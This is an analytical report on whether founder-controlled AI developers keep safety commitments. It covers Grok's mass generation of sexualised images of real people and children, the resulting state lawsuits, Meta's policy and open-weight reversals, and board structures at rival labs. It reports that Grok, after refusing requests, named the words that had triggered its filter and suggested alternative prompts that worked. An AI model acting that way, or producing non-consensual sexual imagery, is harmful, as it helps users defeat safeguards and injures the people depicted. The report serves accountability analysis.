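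Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted on X during 24 hours in early January 2026 and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from the proportion it judged sexualised in a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period.

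Three million in eleven days is about 11,400 an hour, well above Oh's figure. The two estimates used different definitions and covered different days, so both could be right. The three million includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudes, and some of the people shown were presumably imaginary or had asked for the picture themselves.

The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise than it looks. It depends on judgments about the apparent age of people in artificial pictures. It also implies only about 100 such images in the sample (20,000 × 23,000 / 4.6 million), and chance could move a count of that size by about 20% in either direction. Even the bottom of that range, around 18,000, is a very large number of sexualised pictures of children for a company to publish on its own social network. Nearly 30% of those the centre identified were still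 publicly accessible a week or more later, according to Oregon Business Report's *Oregon AG suit against Grok to protect children* (2026), which carries the state's press release.

In January Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok and put the number at "literally zero". He said Grok refused to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts did something unexpected, xAI fixed the bug immediately. His denial and the centre's estimate can both be true, because a sexualised image of a child need not show the child naked, and he spoke only of what he knew. But he did not address most of what people were complaining about, which was pictures of adult women who had not consented.

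Musk did not seem alarmed at first. On 1 January he tagged Grok on X to alter an image to show him in a bikini. As criticism grew, he boasted that Grok was reaching the top of the App Store in one country after another. The market research firm Sensor Tower found that daily downloads of Grok from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. News coverage may have prompted some of those downloads, but xAI had little commercial reason to hurry.

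### Who forced the restrictions of January 2026?

X and xAI restricted the tools twice within a week. The order of events helps show why:

| January 2026 | Pressure from outside | Change by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Public outcry since the New Year | X limits Grok's image editing to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, temporarily blocks Grok | None announced |
| 12 | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | None announced |
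| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says it will stop Grok editing real people into revealing clothing, and block such images where they are illegal |

Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, an Associated Press story, describes the limit to paying users as a response to the Indonesian and Malaysian bans, but the limit came a day before the first ban. It may still have been an attempt to prevent such measures. Critics said that X was now charging for the abuse. Virginia later alleged that the limit raised X's revenue from in-app purchases by 18% in one day. A defender could reply that paying users are easier to trace because they leave payment details.

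The wider restrictions look much more like a concession to governments. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called Grok's role "shocking" when he announced his investigation on 14 January. X announced the new limits later that day. The limits also partly followed the law, since the new block on making such images did not apply where they were legal. Musk had described Grok's operating principle as obeying the laws of each country or state, which leaves legislators to decide what Grok may not do.

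The timing is also evidence that the restrictions did not originate inside the company. X's safety teams had reportedly been warning management for months, and a post in June 2025 about Grok undressing women had drawn more than 27 million views, but neither led to a restriction that stopped it. Once governments began blocking the product and opening investigations, the company took less than a week to impose one. The objections that counted came from government officials, who fit the definition of veto holders because Musk could not replace them.

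Authorities continued to press xAI afterwards. On 16 January, California demanded that xAI stop breaking state law and confirm its next steps within five days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month. A coalition of 35 American attorneys general found the changes insufficient, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026). They asked how xAI would remove the images already in circulation and, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, wanted X users to control whether Grok could edit their content.

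They had reason to be dissatisfied. The Post found that American users could still make such images of real people in the separate Grok app after the announcement. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when they told it that the subject had not consented, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. In November 2026, Virginia state investigators used a test account and found that Grok still sexualised ordinary photographs of real people. When it refused one request, it listed the words that had triggered the filter and gave alternative prompts that worked.

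Virginia was preparing a lawsuit and wanted to find failures, but Reuters, which had no such interest, got a similar result. These tests show what Grok could still do but don't measure how often it did it. The number of images may well have fallen steeply after mid-January, since the worst of the surge came from free accounts in public replies. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) includes a statement in which the company says it tightened its protections promptly and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics.

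### What former employees say about Musk

Musk left his government post in May 2025 and, according to two people who spoke to the Post, was then constantly at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there. At the time, Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Musk repeatedly championed "user active seconds" in meetings, a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. The Post presents the sexual material as part of this push for popularity.

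Their evidence varies a good deal in quality from one claim to the next:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| xAI asked staff to accept work with sexual material | A copy of the waiver and two former employees |
| xAI told companion characters to hold users with emotional and sexual prompts | Source code that the Post obtained and verified |
| Musk pressed for more usage and promoted "user active seconds" | Two unnamed people |
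| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could make sexual images of children or celebrities | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone | One unnamed person's estimate |
| Musk messaged engineers to make Grok more "based" | Ashley St. Clair, speaking under her own name |

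The documents show that xAI deliberately moved into sexual content, but they do not connect Musk to that decision. The claims that involve him come from unnamed people, who describe a demand for more usage that a manager could have met in other ways. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions. The waiver went out weeks before Musk left government, so the change began before he moved back into the office, although he was in charge of the company throughout.

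St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, is the only named witness to his instructions. She told the Post that he was intimately involved with Grok's programming and outputs and could stop the abuse single-handedly. She has seen more than most people, but she is also fighting him for custody and sued xAI on 15 January over images Grok had made of her (Bloomberg Law, *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). "Based" is internet slang for being defiantly unconcerned with other people's approval, so an engineer who received that message could have loosened Grok's politics and left its image filters alone.

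Musk's words are better evidence, at least on adult nudity. In January he announced that in the United States, with the right settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. By publicly stating the rule in that much detail as chief executive, he adopted it, whoever first proposed it. There is no comparable statement about letting every user of X edit photographs of strangers.

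Neglect may explain some of what happened in December. Two people told the Post that X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters mostly caught child abuse material by matching it against a database of known illegal images, so they would not automatically recognise a new picture made by Grok. xAI's AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

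Other safety duties at xAI fell to a small group of senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. The Post gives no reasons for their departures, which may have had nothing to do with the coming release. But xAI lost three of the people best placed to object in the same month that it opened the tools to everyone. Since the scandal, it has advertised new safety jobs and tried to recruit more people to the AI safety team.

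Someone was still responsible for this neglect. Musk either decided how many people worked on safety or appointed whoever did, and X's staff had no independent board to take their warnings to. But founder control is not needed to explain the interest in sexual content. David Evan Harris, who left Meta's responsible AI team in 2023, told the Post that AI companies were lowering their guardrails because they needed to show growth. OpenAI also made plans for adult content, although its chief executive does not have voting control.

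### What three states allege

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, and New Mexico followed on 1 December. They were the first states to do so, although the City of Baltimore (2026) had brought a complaint under its own consumer protection ordinance that March, and more than a dozen individuals had sued over images of themselves. All three states argue that the companies presented Grok as safe when they knew that it was not. They differ in what they say about Musk:

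| State | Is Musk a defendant? | Allegation about his role |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No | He personally pressed staff to loosen the limits on Grok Imagine |
| Oregon | No | Its announcement attributes the choices to the companies |
| New Mexico | Yes | Employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk, and management dismissed or ignored them |

Virginia makes the most direct claim. According to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that Musk pressed staff in 2025, when xAI trailed its rivals in market share. The complaint includes a screenshot of his bikini post. It also alleges that X laid off about half of its trust and safety engineers in November 2025, a month before the release.

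A court finding that Musk gave such instructions would settle much of the question about Grok Imagine. But Virginia's allegation may add little to the Post's account. The Associated Press notes that both November lawsuits draw heavily on investigative journalism, so the complaint may repeat the Post's claim without independent evidence.

Virginia also relies on text that xAI published itself. In Grok's system prompt, xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that a person is underage. The second statement is true because some teenagers are 18 or 19, but it is a reckless default for a model that can undress people in photographs. xAI's public collection of prompts stops six weeks before the flood began, so it does not show which instructions Grok was following by then.

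Oregon's suit names four companies. The state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, called the weak safeguards "an intentional business decision that they purposely profited off of" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026), but did not say who made the decision. Anews reported that both states had also sued Musk, but the lists of defendants in the Associated Press and Newsweek reports do not include him.

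New Mexico went further and sued Musk personally. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 83-page complaint also names five companies. The state says that Grok made sexual images of real children who live there. Its central claim about Musk concerns what he knew, which is easier to prove than that he gave an order, because a single email to him might be enough. Infobae also reports an allegation that xAI tried to make Grok more likely to produce such material when it updated the model, which would mean the images were not a side effect of some other improvement.

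By early December 2026 no court had ruled on the allegations, and the court in Richmond had not set a date for a first hearing in Virginia's case. The attorneys general in all three states are elected politicians, and a complaint contains only one side's case. SpaceX blames users who deliberately broke its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, and it has sued at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse material. That defence is stronger where users traded elaborate prompts than where Grok complied with plain requests.

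The lawsuits could eventually reveal who decided. The states can ask a judge to order the companies to hand over internal messages, including any warnings from staff to Musk and any replies from him. In New Mexico, Musk could also have to answer personally, and his 82% of the votes at SpaceX would not help him there.

### Did xAI break a promise?

xAI's most formal safety commitments are in its safety framework. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other leading developers promised to publish such documents. xAI released a draft in February 2025, which applied only to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The date passed in May without one. The finished framework appeared in August, about three months late and in the same month as the "spicy" preset.

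xAI broke a small but specific promise when it missed that deadline. But the framework is mainly about people using a model to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, and about developers losing control of a model, so even a stricter framework of the same kind would not have affected the editing of photographs on X. xAI can also revise the framework without any outsider's consent, and it issued a newer version in 2026.

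On adult nudity, xAI reversed an internal practice but not a public commitment. It had marketed Grok from the outset as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", so users had no reason to expect it to be prudish. They did not know about the internal advice to skip sexual material in training.

For photographs of real people, however, X's written rules still promised "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity while Grok, an account run by the same company, posted such images in public. Musk's earlier reversals at Twitter were visible because he announced them or deleted a page. This time the company changed the product but not the rules, so comparing successive versions of X's rules would not have revealed the change.

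By the four tests, the December release contradicted an existing commitment, but it isn't clear that one person decided on it or that it was made without deliberation. The person who approved it is unknown. If the former employees are right, safety staff had reviewed the danger, at least informally, and management went ahead anyway, which is closer to overruling a review than skipping one. The release was also not abrupt, because users had been complaining publicly about Grok undressing women for six months before xAI gave the tool to everyone.

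## How were Meta's policy reversals decided?

Mark Zuckerberg himself announced Meta's biggest change of content policy in recent years, whereas nobody outside xAI knows who approved the release of Grok's image editing tools in December 2025. He made the announcement in a video on 7 January 2025, and three days later he told an interviewer that this was how things were going to be. It is harder to establish his part in Meta's later decisions to keep a leading AI model closed, withdraw rules on how its chatbots could talk to children and replace its safety framework.

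### Forty days from Thanksgiving

The January announcement changed four things. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rated the accuracy of posts, and began replacing it with Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. It loosened its hate speech rules, for example by letting people call gay and transgender people mentally ill. It focused automated detection mainly on serious violations such as terrorism and child exploitation, and would act on lesser ones only after a user complained. It also began recommending more political posts, which it had limited since 2021. Meta's human rights report for 2025 lists all four as ways to reduce the risk that its moderation limits free expression (Meta, 2026).

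The fullest account of the decisions is a New York Times article, republished by Deccan Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, executives and advisers. Zuckerberg visited Donald Trump, then president-elect, in Florida over Thanksgiving (28 November) and afterwards decided on sweeping changes. Meta would normally spend months on such changes and invite comments from employees, civic leaders and others. Zuckerberg instead picked a team of no more than a dozen, insisted on no leaks, and led the rewriting of the hate speech policy himself. The team worked through the holidays in video calls and late-night group chats. Meta announced the changes about 40 days after the visit.

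Most of Meta's 72,000 employees learned of the changes when the public did. Staff across the policy division usually review significant revisions, but most had no chance to comment on this one. The people Zuckerberg did consult were unlikely to resist. Joel Kaplan, a policy executive with strong Republican ties, enthusiastically supported the changes, and Zuckerberg promoted him to head of global policy to carry them out. Zuckerberg had also talked about his frustration with progressives policing speech to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board. In Tsebelis's terms, these advisers' preferred policies were already close to Zuckerberg's, so consulting them ruled out few options.

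The haste affected the training materials for moderators, some of which were contradictory, according to two employees who saw them. According to one passage, Facebook would forbid a user to write that white people have mental illness but allow the same sentence about gay people. After The Intercept published excerpts, Meta locked staff out of the documents.

Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, read the Times account of a small team as a sign of planning rather than carelessness. He argued that companies consult at length on changes they want to be uncontroversial, and use a tight team for changes they know will cause a row. On this view, Zuckerberg thought carefully about the process and chose secrecy on purpose. That is probably right, and it makes the decision less impulsive than Musk's ban on links to rival networks, which lasted about a day. But the change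 was still undeliberated, because it skipped the usual review.

There is unusually good evidence that Mark Zuckerberg made the decision alone. Most of the Times's sources are unnamed and Meta declined to comment, but Zuckerberg confirmed the main point on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 January. He said he now had much greater command of what he thought the policy should be, and "this is how it's going to be going forward".

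When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in January 2025, it reversed a policy dating from 2016, but it had never promised to keep the programme. It had, however, publicly committed to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to look for harm their decisions may do to people's rights and to consult those affected. If Meta broke a promise, it was this one about how it would make decisions.

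### The Oversight Board asks for a review

The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its moderation, made the first formal complaint about that procedure. Meta has to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice. Zuckerberg's decision surprised the board, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*.

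On 29 April 2025 the Oversight Board published decisions in eleven cases, its first since the changes. The board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* noted concerns that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without telling the public what human rights review, if any, it had done beforehand. One of the board's 17 recommendations was that Meta examine how the new hate speech rules might harm gay and transgender people, immigrants and people in poorer countries, and update the board every six months.

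The board objected mostly to how Meta had made the decision and was not simply defending stricter rules. In the same batch of cases, a majority let Meta leave up two videos because they concerned a live public debate. One showed a transgender woman being confronted for using a women's bathroom. The board also said that the January changes had not affected the outcome of any of the eleven cases.

Meta replied in June, on its page for the case, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024). It said it had assessed the risks before 7 January and had considered that other policies and user reports would still catch some harmful content. So Meta did do some review. But a review that nobody outside has seen, by people who already know what the chief executive wants, is close to the last row of the worked example on veto holders, where loyal appointees don't make a promise any more likely to be kept.

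Meta gave the same response to all four recommendations in that case, "assessing feasibility". Nine months later, it published an update for the second half of 2025 that listed the human rights recommendation under the same status. Meta wrote that it had begun to consider options and planned to say more in its next report. It was also still assessing whether to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, and it had not published the comparison of Community Notes with fact-checking that the board wanted.

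According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 board recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. This figure may overstate Meta's responsiveness, because a recommendation can remain under exploration indefinitely and still count towards the 80%.

Meta's two human rights reports add little about how the changes were decided. Meta (2025) left the January 2025 changes out of its report for 2024, published in December 2025, saying they fell outside the reporting year. The report for 2025 says that Meta discussed the impact of the changes with human rights groups, academics and others during that year. The new rules were already in force by then, so these discussions came too late to shape them.

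Meta did return to consultation on a smaller question. In November 2025 the Oversight Board agreed to Meta's request for advice on which countries to leave out when it extended Community Notes abroad. The board published its advice in March 2026 as *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*. It thought the notes could improve online discussion if Meta rolled them out with enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but it warned about countries with repressive governments, among others. Meta evidently chooses when to consult, since it had adopted Community Notes in the United States without asking the board.

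### What has happened on the platforms since?

Meta's figures on the effects of its policy changes are mostly reassuring, though two measures worsened at first. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that violent content became more common on Facebook in early 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its attempts to make fewer enforcement mistakes. The prevalence of bullying and harassment, an estimate of how often people see it, also rose, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. By the end of the year, Meta described prevalence as consistent in most areas, and violent content on Facebook had fallen.

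Prevalence is a poor measure of the hate speech changes, however, because Meta counts only posts that break its rules, and it changed those rules in January 2025. Suppose that 100 of every million views were of posts banned as hateful under the old policy, and that 40 of those views were of posts allowed under the new one. Prevalence would fall to 60 per million even if users behaved the same. Views of hateful posts that are still banned could then rise by two thirds before prevalence returned to 100. Prevalence could therefore stay flat after January 2025 despite a substantial rise in views of posts that would have been banned as hateful under the old policy.

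Meta had also promised to remove fewer harmless posts by mistake, and it has a better case that it succeeded here. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%. Some of that fall would come from removing fewer posts, since a company that halves its removals and keeps the same error rate also halves its errors. More usefully, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct by mid-2026. Without an equivalent figure from 2024, it is unclear how much accuracy improved.

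The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress from both parties, without relying on Meta's definitions. It reported that violent threats and hate quadrupled in the six months after the changes, while bullying and threats against Trump doubled. The researchers blamed both looser speech policies and greater exposure to political content, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

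The cause is hard to isolate because a new US president took office two weeks after the announcement and political tempers were high. Zuckerberg also decided to put more political posts in people's feeds, which would have led more of them to their representatives' pages. That change was separate from the looser rules on hate. Meta responded, in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", but that measure has the problem described above.

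Threats against politicians probably did increase, and the January package probably contributed, though nobody has shown by how much. This is relevant to whether a slower process would have been worthwhile, but not to whether the decision was unilateral. If someone had asked in December 2024 how Meta would measure hate speech under a new definition, the company might have agreed to keep counting under the old one as well for a year.

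### Was openness ever promised?

Zuckerberg's other well-known change of direction took much longer. From 2023, Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open-weight models (ones whose weights anybody can download, run and modify) from a large American company. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, in which he compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced its closed competitors, and wrote that Meta was committed to open source AI. A year later, in a letter on what he called personal superintelligence, he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without its weights. In August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with its weights.

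Zuckerberg spent most of the 2024 essay arguing that openness was good for developers, for the world and for Meta. He was frank about Meta's own interest. Selling access to models was not Meta's main business, so giving them away lost it less revenue than it would lose OpenAI, and he did not want to rely on a competitor's closed system as he had relied on Apple's phones. A reader could work out from these reasons when the policy might change, since they would weaken if models became a business for Meta or if a very capable model became dangerous to release.

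Zuckerberg had also given companies building on Llama a fairly plain warning that future models might not all be free. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, three months before the essay, he said, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He added that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

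Zuckerberg's use of "committed" in the essay still matters because developers and legislators heard it from the one person with the power to keep that commitment. But he named no future model or period, so no single closed release could contradict him, and Meta has not abandoned open weights altogether, since it released Muse Glimmer. Muse Spark is best described as a retreat from a policy he had advocated. The retreat was not abrupt, since the closed release came nine months after he expressed a reservation.

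The New York Times reported in July 2025 that senior people in Meta's new lab had discussed moving to closed models and that any such change would need Zuckerberg's approval. He could therefore block the change and probably had the final say, but the idea may have come from the researchers he had just hired at great expense. A chief executive with 1% of the votes would also expect to make this kind of decision.

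Meta could restore its old hate speech policy tomorrow, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. This difference favours a leader who is cautious about open release, because a developer that promised to release everything would be committing to an irreversible step with models whose abilities it did not yet know. Meta's openness had many critics among AI safety researchers, and some critics would consider it an improvement that the company's commitment to open release became less durable.

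### Chatbot rules that many people approved

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that gave staff and contractors standards for acceptable chatbot behaviour. One passage allowed chatbots to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Another forbade them to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they had been erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

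According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the document, as did its chief ethicist, so it was neither hasty nor one man's whim. Each department could presumably have objected, yet the approved document permitted something that the company could not defend for even a day once it was public.

The extra reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model help only if they make different mistakes. Lawyers, lobbyists and engineers may all read a document mainly for legal risk, political risk and whether a machine can apply it, and assume that someone else has considered the effect on children. If so, having four signatures mainly makes the rule look more carefully considered than it was.

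Meta's child-safety staff seem to have objected, at least to the chatbots themselves. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of minors on its platforms, and in January 2026 the state filed internal emails and messages obtained for the case. Reuters reported that safety staff had argued in early 2024 against companion chatbots built for romance, including ones that played characters under 18.

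The same records are the best evidence of what Zuckerberg did. In March 2024 an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". According to notes from a meeting that February, he wanted less restrictive rules than his staff had proposed, in the name of choice, but he also wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers and to block romance between adults and characters presented as under 18.

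This evidence is second-hand, since none of the filed messages that Reuters described came from Zuckerberg himself. A manager might say "Mark's decision" to end an argument, whether or not Zuckerberg had decided anything. Meta also accused the state of selecting documents to give a false impression. Even so, two separate records from February and March 2024 agree. If they are accurate, Zuckerberg overruled the people with the most relevant expertise on parental controls but agreed with them on some of the worst cases.

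The chatbot rules do not fit the four tests well. Meta had not published them, so the public could not rely on them before Reuters revealed them. As far as anyone can tell, Meta deliberated before approving them. After the report, it quickly withdrew them, a reversal that was good by nearly everyone's standards. Two weeks after the article, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and that October it announced the kind of parental controls its staff had apparently asked for in 2024. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether.

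The number of people who saw a policy is not enough to show that Meta deliberated over it. With both the January 2025 changes and the chatbot rules, the people most likely to object may have had no power to block the policy. Zuckerberg excluded them from the discussions of the January 2025 changes. They were apparently included in those about the chatbot rules, but the decisive approvals came from other departments.

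### Who may release a dangerous model?

Meta's safety framework has the same gap, at least on paper. Like xAI, Meta promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such a document, and unlike xAI it had a finished one by the following February. Its *Frontier AI Framework* deals with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. It sorts models into three levels by how much they would help somebody cause a catastrophe:

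| Risk level | What the model would do | What Meta undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help towards the catastrophe | Consider release, with suitable safeguards |
| High | Help significantly, but not enough to make it possible | Hold back release until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Make possible a catastrophe that could not happen without it | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |

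These are real commitments, and the bottom two rows are specific enough that a breach would be clear. But Meta classifies models by judgement rather than by a score on a fixed test. Researchers inside and outside the company contribute, and their work is reviewed by what the framework calls senior-level decision-makers, who answer to Zuckerberg. He could not release a model rated "high" without publicly contradicting the framework, but a lenient judgement would be enough to get a borderline model rated "moderate".

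The framework's use of the word "uniquely" to define the critical level somewhat supports that reading. If a determined group could cause the same disaster with a rival's model, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it. As other developers release more capable systems, a model that would have counted as critical in 2025 could therefore drop to a lower risk level without becoming any safer.

Meta replaced this document in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds the danger that people might lose control of a model. This makes Meta's promise broader, unlike the reversals described above. But Meta did not need anyone else's agreement to make the change, and it could narrow the list of dangers in the next version the same way.

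Neither framework covers the subjects of Meta's most visible policy reversals. A chatbot flirting with a 13-year-old and a looser rule on insults are not catastrophic risks in this sense. A company can therefore make all the changes described so far and still comply fully with its safety framework.

### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to focus on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said Meta had done this as part of its daily work, without asking other companies to go first.

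Defenders of founder control would predict this. A delay of several months costs money in a race with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Meta was spending enormous sums on AI. If the delay happened as he describes it, this case comes closest of those here to Shleifer and Summers's honest manager, whom nobody can punish for keeping an expensive promise.

There is reason for caution, though, because the only source is Zuckerberg, and he was arguing a point. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down together, and Zuckerberg replied that each company could set its own pace. His account of Meta having already slowed down by itself supported that reply. He did not say what the safety work had found or when the delay began. It is also uncertain which product he meant, since ETV Bharat calls Muse a model and Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que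 cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad"* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent.

Products are also delayed for more ordinary reasons. The New York Times had reported in March 2026 that Meta was postponing a new model because it did worse than rivals' models in internal tests. That may have been a separate delay, but companies with two reasons for a delay usually give the more flattering one.

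Zuckerberg explained the delay by writing that any laboratory has an incentive to be careful, because people will not want agents that disobey them and because a company whose model causes harm may have to pay for it. His voting control plays no part in this explanation. If he is right about those incentives, a developer with dispersed shareholders would also have waited. Infobae notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which has a controlling leader, were by then in favour of slowing down before launching new models.

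In the same post, he wrote that Meta had committed to using most of its computing power to serve people rather than to race towards AI that improves itself. This commitment may be a better test of his control than the delay, because the temptation to break it will grow if a rival pulls ahead by pursuing self-improving AI. Outsiders would currently find it hard to tell whether Meta had kept its word, so it would help if the company published how it divides its computing power.

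### Politics, competition and regulation

Each of these decisions has at least one explanation that does not involve founder control. The obvious one for January 2025 is politics. Trump had won the election two months earlier, and Meta gave $1 million to his inaugural fund. Zuckerberg had testified to Congress eight times during the previous two administrations and wanted to be seen as someone who could work with Trump, according to sources in The Nightly's *Why Meta had to 'bend the knee to Trump'*. The federal government was also about to take Meta to trial in an antitrust case.

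Zuckerberg denied that he was appeasing the new administration, but Ortutay (2025) reported that he had named the recent elections as a catalyst. He told Rogan that waiting until after the vote had let him take a "cultural pulse". Ortutay also noted that Meta was following Musk's X, which had already loosened its rules and relied on notes written by users.

Politics explains the direction and timing of Meta's reversals better than it explains how they were decided. Many American companies courted the new president that winter, regardless of who controlled their votes, and Meta might well have dropped its fact-checkers even with dispersed shareholders. But it would have been less likely to do so in 40 days, over the holidays and without its own policy staff knowing. Still, no director is known to have objected, and the investors who voted in 2026 showed little support for the safety proposals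 put to them, so Zuckerberg may not have needed his 61% of the votes.

Zuckerberg also presented the old rules as something the Biden administration and the media had pressed on him. If so, he had accepted them while holding the same majority of votes, so that majority had not protected him from outside pressure. But once the pressure eased, it meant that nobody inside Meta could hold him to policies he had never much liked, as one would expect from Goshen and Hamdani's theory.

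Competition better explains the reversal on open models. By 2025 Llama had fallen behind its closed rivals and Meta was paying very high salaries to catch up, which made giving away the results less attractive. Competition may also explain the chatbot rules, since a companion that flirts keeps people talking longer. Any chief executive in the industry would have faced both pressures.

Regulation, or the fear of it, was the main reason Meta tightened its rules or kept existing safeguards. Meta rewrote its chatbot rules after a press inquiry and tightened them further while senators were investigating and a trial was approaching. It ended fact-checking only in the United States and kept using independent fact-checkers elsewhere throughout 2025, including in Europe, where the law requires large platforms to address the risks they create. Zuckerberg's voting control was the same in every country,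 so it cannot explain that difference. The looser hate speech rules, however, applied worldwide from the start, although 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, according to the Oversight Board.

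## Do developers without a controlling leader keep their commitments longer?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each withdrawn or weakened a published safety commitment since the start of 2025, and none of them has a chief executive who controls the votes. Broken promises at Meta and X are therefore evidence against founder control only if those companies break promises sooner, or more abruptly, than others do. Microsoft, the fourth large developer in the comparison group, has no well-known reversal of this kind.

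### Who can overrule the chief executive?

At all four companies the board can dismiss the chief executive. They differ in who chooses the board:

| Developer and chief executive | Votes he controls alone | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | 1.6%, plus one of seven votes on how to use a further 50.1% | A trust chooses four of seven, shareholders the other three |
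| OpenAI, Sam Altman | No controlling stake | A nonprofit foundation |
| Microsoft, Satya Nadella | Well under 1% | All shareholders, with one vote per share |
| Alphabet, Sundar Pichai | Well under 1% | In effect Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |

Microsoft, like most large public companies, has no controlling shareholder. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which each hold less than a tenth of its shares, and every director stands for election each year. Dissatisfied investors could force Nadella out, much as Elliott Management nearly forced Jack Dorsey out at Twitter.

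Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ten-vote shares like Meta's. Google's founders, Page and Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes, but neither has a majority alone. They gave up their management posts in December 2019 and kept only their board seats, and Pichai runs the company. Alphabet should behave like Meta if ten-vote shares are enough to cause abrupt reversals, and more like Microsoft if the cause is one person having both the votes and the top job.

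Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and hold a special share that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. They now elect four of seven, but according to Anthropic, their appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

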